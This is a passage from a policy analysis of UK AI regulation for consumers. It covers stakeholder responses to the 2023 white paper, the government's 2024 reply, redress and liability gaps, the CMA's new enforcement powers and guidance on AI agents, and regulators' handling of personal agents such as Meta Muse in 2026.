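The CMA considered that consumer law already entitled people to know how a company's AI influenced their choices online, which weakens the argument for a new right. But it also accepted limits on what companies should publish, to protect confidential information and stop people from gaming the system. In those cases it wanted firms to be fully open with regulators. A regulator might then see how an insurer's algorithm worked, but customers would have to rely on the regulator to check it.

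The summary of Which?'s response is too general for a comparison, so the table's row for Which? is based on its evidence to the Commons committee and the financial regulators.

| Respondent | Legal status of the principles | Regulators' powers and resources | Redress | Telling people about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | Mandatory | Expert advisers for regulators; AI expertise at the FCA | Regulators to say who owes it and where to seek it | Financial firms to disclose personalised pricing |
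| UK Finance | Voluntary first; cautious about a duty on regulators | More resources; possible "handbrake" for ministers | Largely adequate in finance; other sectors may need more | No new statutory duty |
| CBI | Voluntary; no duty on regulators | More resources | Central guidance on liability | No general requirement |
| techUK | Supported the government's approach | More funding; review risks before adding powers | No specific request | No specific request |
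| CIPL | Supported the government's approach | Closer cooperation | Rights of review for high-impact decisions | Always, for generative AI |
| Institute of Directors advisers | Legislation | A dedicated AI regulator | No specific request | No specific request |
| Publishers Association | Duty on regulators not enough; new law may be necessary | More of both | Stronger, including for past copyright infringement | Disclose AI use, tools and data sources |
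| CMA | Voluntary first, with monitoring | Adequate powers and resources essential | Clear routes, including some outside court | Existing rights, with limits for confidentiality |

### A technology trade body's position in 2026

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an international trade body for technology firms, responded in 2026 when the DRCF asked for views on AI and consumers. Many of its members are developing generative AI and AI agents.

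CCIA's *Response to Call for Input Consumer interest and AI* opposed standardised disclosures about how AI services behave and use data. It compared them to cookie banners, which people click through without reading. It also argued that a standard promise such as "does not retain data" could restrict how a company later developed its product. CCIA preferred notices within the product, suited to what the person was doing.

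It cited a poll it had commissioned in which 51% of respondents would be concerned if the UK regulated AI more than other countries did, while 35% would not. This does not show that people want weak protection, since someone could want rules on AI but not stricter ones than other countries have. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute had described a national survey to the parliamentary group in 2023 in which 62% chose laws and regulations as something that would make them more comfortable with AI.

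CCIA was also wary of extending duties like the FCA's Consumer Duty to other sectors, because good outcomes would be hard to define and measure across so many uses of AI. UK Finance had cited the Consumer Duty as a reason banks did not need new AI rules. That reason does not apply to sectors without an equivalent duty.

CCIA did not answer the DRCF's questions about what redress mechanisms existed, how accessible they were and whether consumers trusted them. It saw no general case for strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Where one company builds a service on another's model, CCIA wanted the company that controls the service and deals with the customer to be accountable.

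That would at least tell the customer where to start. But in 2023 UK Finance warned that a small firm using a widely available AI tool might bear the legal risk without the expertise to manage it or the bargaining power to get the information it needed from the developer. Such a firm might also be unable to explain to a customer what had gone wrong.

In its *Response to Call for Input Regulatory, policymakers, industry & consumer tools*, CCIA wanted regulators to check whether existing consumer law was sufficient before writing new rules. It rejected a general right to opt out of AI, which is now part of ordinary services such as spam filters and maps. For AI agents it proposed "legal continuity", meaning that using an agent should not change whether something is legal.

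Which? would presumably welcome the first half of that rule, since a company should not escape consumer law by using an agent. But the same law can protect people less when an agent is involved. Which? fears, for example, that banks might then refuse Section 75 credit card claims. Leaving the law unchanged would not settle whether those customers could get their money back.

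## The government's reply and what consumers gained

The UK government published its reply on 6 February 2024, seven and a half months after the consultation closed. It left the five principles without legal force and put off most of what consumer advocates had asked for. The most useful change for consumers came from a separate reform of general consumer law that was already before Parliament.

### Who responded and what they wanted

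DSIT received 409 written responses, of which 359 remained after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. It also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings. Businesses, trade associations and trade unions sent 132 of the 359 responses, and smaller firms sent another 37. Charities, non-profits and campaign groups sent 28. The government cautioned that the responses might not represent public opinion.

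The government's reply does not mention Which? or connect any decision to it. This does not show that officials ignored Which?, because the list of respondents covers only those who used the online survey and agreed to publication. The list also omits UK Finance and the CBI.

Most respondents thought that people harmed by AI lacked adequate ways to challenge a decision or get redress. They said that people often cannot tell when AI has harmed them, and that going to court costs too much. Many wanted the government to clarify legal rights and responsibilities, and some wanted a single redress body for all sectors, such as an AI ombudsman. Participants in roundtables with civil society groups and small businesses strongly supported an ombudsman and expected it to receive many small complaints, such as one over the insurance customer's £160.

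Most respondents also agreed that a duty to have due regard to the principles would strengthen regulators' mandates, though nearly a quarter thought regulators would need more resources to carry it out. Around a third wanted further legislation on specific points, and many of the suggestions were for wider regulatory powers, particularly powers to investigate. A couple of respondents wanted any duty to fall on companies instead of regulators.

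These proportions need some care because the government summarised the answers twice, in the main text and in an annex, and the two summaries do not always match. The government defines "most" as a substantial majority and "over half" as anything above 50%.

| Question | Main text | Annex C |
|---|---|---|
| Are current routes to redress adequate? | "Most" thought not | "Over half" thought not |
| Would a duty on regulators strengthen their mandates? | "Most" agreed | "Over half" agreed |
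| Would existing law allocate responsibility for AI fairly? | "A majority" disagreed | "Most" disagreed or were neutral |
| What would disclosing the use of AI do? | A majority agreed it "would improve transparency" | A majority agreed it "would adequately ensure transparency" |

The annex version of the statement on responsibility for AI could be true even if fewer than half of respondents disagreed. The last row of the table has the same confusion over the two wordings of question 1, as the government reported a majority for both wordings.

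### Why the government did not legislate

The UK government accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". But it thought binding rules introduced too early could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. It would consider legislating only if voluntary measures and existing legal powers were not enough, and it had found a targeted measure that would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition.

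That test is hard to meet for consumer harms, because someone has to show that existing protections have failed, and respondents had just told the government that AI-related harm is hard to identify. A lack of complaints could mean that customers are being treated well, or that they don't know an algorithm is involved.

The government made a case for future binding rules on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. These models have so many uses that no single regulator's remit covers them, and existing law tends to apply more to the business that uses a model than to its developer. In the government's example, a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The developer trained the model on biased employment data, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Her discrimination claim would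 usually be against the firm, although the developer was better placed to prevent the bias.

A customer of a bank or shop could be in a similar position. Rules for developers might prevent some of these problems, but the government did not propose letting the customer claim against the developer. It left open whether liability law needed to change.

The government's reply on current risks mostly described work already under way. The ICO had updated its guidance on fairness in AI, officials were reviewing whether criminal law covered offences committed with AI, and new security requirements were due for connected products such as smart speakers. The government also required its departments to use a standard for publishing information about the algorithms that help them make decisions. It set no equivalent requirement for companies and promised only to keep assessing which transparency measures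 would be most useful.

### Mandatory principles

The government deferred deciding whether to give the principles legal force. It still anticipated placing a duty on regulators after a trial period, but intended to evaluate whether the duty was necessary. The duty would not have bound companies, so it would have fallen short of the mandatory principles that Which? had requested in its evidence to the Commons committee. The UK still had no general AI statute in 2026.

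In the meantime the UK government asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, covering the risks in their sectors, what they were doing about them, whether they had the right skills, and their work for the next 12 months. One of the 14 was the Legal Services Board, whose sector includes AI will-writing services, where the white paper had identified a gap. A published plan lets consumer groups see and criticise what a regulator intends to do, but it places no obligation on firms, whether inside or outside the regulator's remit.

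### Expertise and coordination

The government offered most in this area. It announced £10 million to help regulators, particularly those with less experience, develop AI skills and tools. Split equally among the 14 regulators, this would be about £700,000 each, although the government had not decided how to divide the money. The £10 million was at the very bottom of the "tens of millions" that techUK's Katherine Holden had accepted as a rough figure. The same announcement included £80 million for AI research hubs.

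Over three quarters of respondents had supported a pooled team of AI experts to help regulators, which was the white paper's nearest equivalent to the advisory group Which? wanted. The government chose the fund instead, because regulators had said they needed skills specific to their own fields and because it wanted to protect their independence. These reasons are reasonable, but a small regulator may find it hard to recruit specialists even with a grant.

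The government promised a steering committee of officials and key regulators by spring 2024 to support coordination, and it published guidance on applying the principles. Many respondents had wanted consumer representatives to help monitor the framework. The government agreed to consult outside groups, but its description of the committee did not include them.

The government also funded a pilot service, run by the DRCF, to advise firms whose products fell under several regulators. The insurance customer has a similar problem working out where to complain, but the government announced no advice service for her. Nearly half of respondents to the question about helping consumers use AI with confidence wanted people to be able to identify when and how an organisation was using it. The government's response to that group of questions contained no new measures for consumers.

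### Redress

The UK government expected regulators to clarify existing routes to redress and promised to keep studying liability. It did not take up the proposal for an AI ombudsman or set a date for finishing its work on liability. Which? had asked regulators to specify where people should seek redress and who owes it, so the government partly accepted the first request and deferred the second.

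The most specific protection in the reply came from a data protection bill. People affected by a significant decision made solely by a computer would have been entitled to information about it, and could have given their side, asked for a human to intervene and contested the result. But the bill would also have let firms make such decisions in more circumstances. It lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later combined similar protections with similar freedom for firms. These rights are useful to someone who knows that a computer made the decision, but they do not cover legal fees or speed up a complaint.

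### Enforcement powers

The government confirmed it would review gaps in regulators' powers and remits. It described this as ongoing work and gave no deadline. Which? had mainly wanted the FCA to use the powers it already had, but many other respondents thought some regulators needed new ones.

Regulators' remits were still in question in 2026, when the Mills Review recommended that the FCA examine whether general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under financial regulation, according to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026). People who follow a chatbot's bad financial advice may be unable to complain under the FCA's rules, as a bank's customers can.

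The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA new powers. The government's reply had mentioned the bill only as a way to deal with competition problems in AI markets, but the Act's consumer provisions probably matter more to ordinary shoppers. The bill was before Parliament while the AI consultation was still open, so the new powers did not result from Which?'s response to the white paper or anyone else's.

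Under the powers it gained in April 2025, the CMA can investigate a firm, send it provisional findings, consider its response and then decide for itself whether the firm has broken the law. It can order the firm to change its conduct and compensate customers, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The firm can appeal to a court. The Act did not give Which? the same powers.

### How consumer law applies to a refund

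The CMA's guidance on AI agents, published in March 2026, gives the example of a business that uses an agent to process refunds. The agent has to take account of the customer's rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 if the goods are faulty, and under regulations from 2013 if the customer has changed their mind. It also has to apply any better terms the business has promised, such as a longer returns period.

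Suppose a shop gives customers 60 days to return goods. A man asks for a refund on day 40, and the shop's AI agent refuses because it applied only the 14-day legal right to cancel an online order. Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the shop is responsible for the mistake just as it would be for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. The CMA expects the shop to have someone with suitable experience review the agent's conversations regularly, and to fix any problems it finds quickly.

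This customer is in a much better position than the woman with the £720 insurance policy. He knows that the shop has refused him, he can compare the refusal with the shop's published policy, and he knows which company is responsible. She has none of this information. Refund law can protect him without mentioning AI, while her case depends on what the insurer discloses or a regulator finds.

Even in the refund case, the CMA's powers are limited to practices that harm consumers collectively, and it does not settle individual disputes. The CMA might investigate and order refunds if the agent had refused hundreds of valid requests, but a customer affected by a single mistake would have to persuade the shop to correct it or bring a small claim in court.

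### Whether the CMA has used its powers on AI

The CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new powers by October 2026. Emma Cochrane, who leads the CMA's consumer protection work, reported in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that since April 2026 the CMA had settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. Only the redress goes directly to customers, and it made up less than a fifth of what firms had to pay.

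Cochrane described only one AI-related investigation, into Microsoft. The CMA opened it in July 2026 over concerns about how the company had told customers of changes to Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of AI features such as Copilot. Cochrane did not report a finding. The case is about how Microsoft presented a product that contains AI, so it may not establish much about AI agents that wrongly refuse refunds or algorithms that set unfair prices.

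The CMA therefore had a credible power to fine firms over AI, but it had not announced a finding against any firm, and its guidance remained largely untested. That is not necessarily a failure, as consumer-facing agents were still new and the guidance was only seven months old.

### Personal AI agents and the position in late 2026

The Labour government elected in 2024 continued to rely on existing regulators. In January 2026 it asked 19 of them to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year, according to *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, by DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT). Annual reports are an improvement on the single update requested in 2024, but the emphasis had changed. The 2024 request concentrated on risks and regulators' ability to deal with them. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered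 innovation* (2026), Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, the ministers in charge of the two departments, began their letter with economic growth as "a top priority for the government".

The regulators were more specific about consumers. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, the four member regulators explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) published a letter telling ministers what its members expected of firms launching these agents.

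Meta launched one of them, Muse, in the UK eight days later. The CMA (2026) had discussed the launch with Meta for several weeks, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say what the changes were, but it had stressed that the terms should reflect customers' legal rights. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme on data protection, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).

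This is the clearest example of regulators improving an AI product for UK consumers before it went on sale, without an AI statute or a fine. The CMA's power to impose large fines may have helped, though the CMA did not attribute the changes to that power. The method also depends on companies approaching regulators early, and in their letter to ministers the regulators complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, quoted the complaint in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026). He also criticised ministers for leaving a further gap, as he knew of no senior figure who had published a position on AI agents that use public services on people's behalf.

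The CMA also advised consumers, for example, to check how much an AI agent can do without asking and to start with its most limited settings. With the other DRCF regulators, it set up a form for people to report their experiences. The form may help regulators spot problems, but people cannot use it to claim compensation. The ICO was planning a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents.

The DRCF had meanwhile returned to redress in its *Call for Input* (2026), issued in June. After asking about existing redress mechanisms, it asked whether access to an ombudsman increased confidence and whether regulators should mandate strict liability. It suggested that leaving individual consumers to manage the risks of AI might not be efficient, because people may lack the interest or understanding that consent requests and terms and conditions depend on.

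DSIT had asked a similar question about redress in 2023, and most respondents said that existing routes were inadequate. The second call closed on 2 September 2026. The DRCF had published no findings by early December, saying only that the responses might inform later work such as webinars, roundtables and a forum in 2027.
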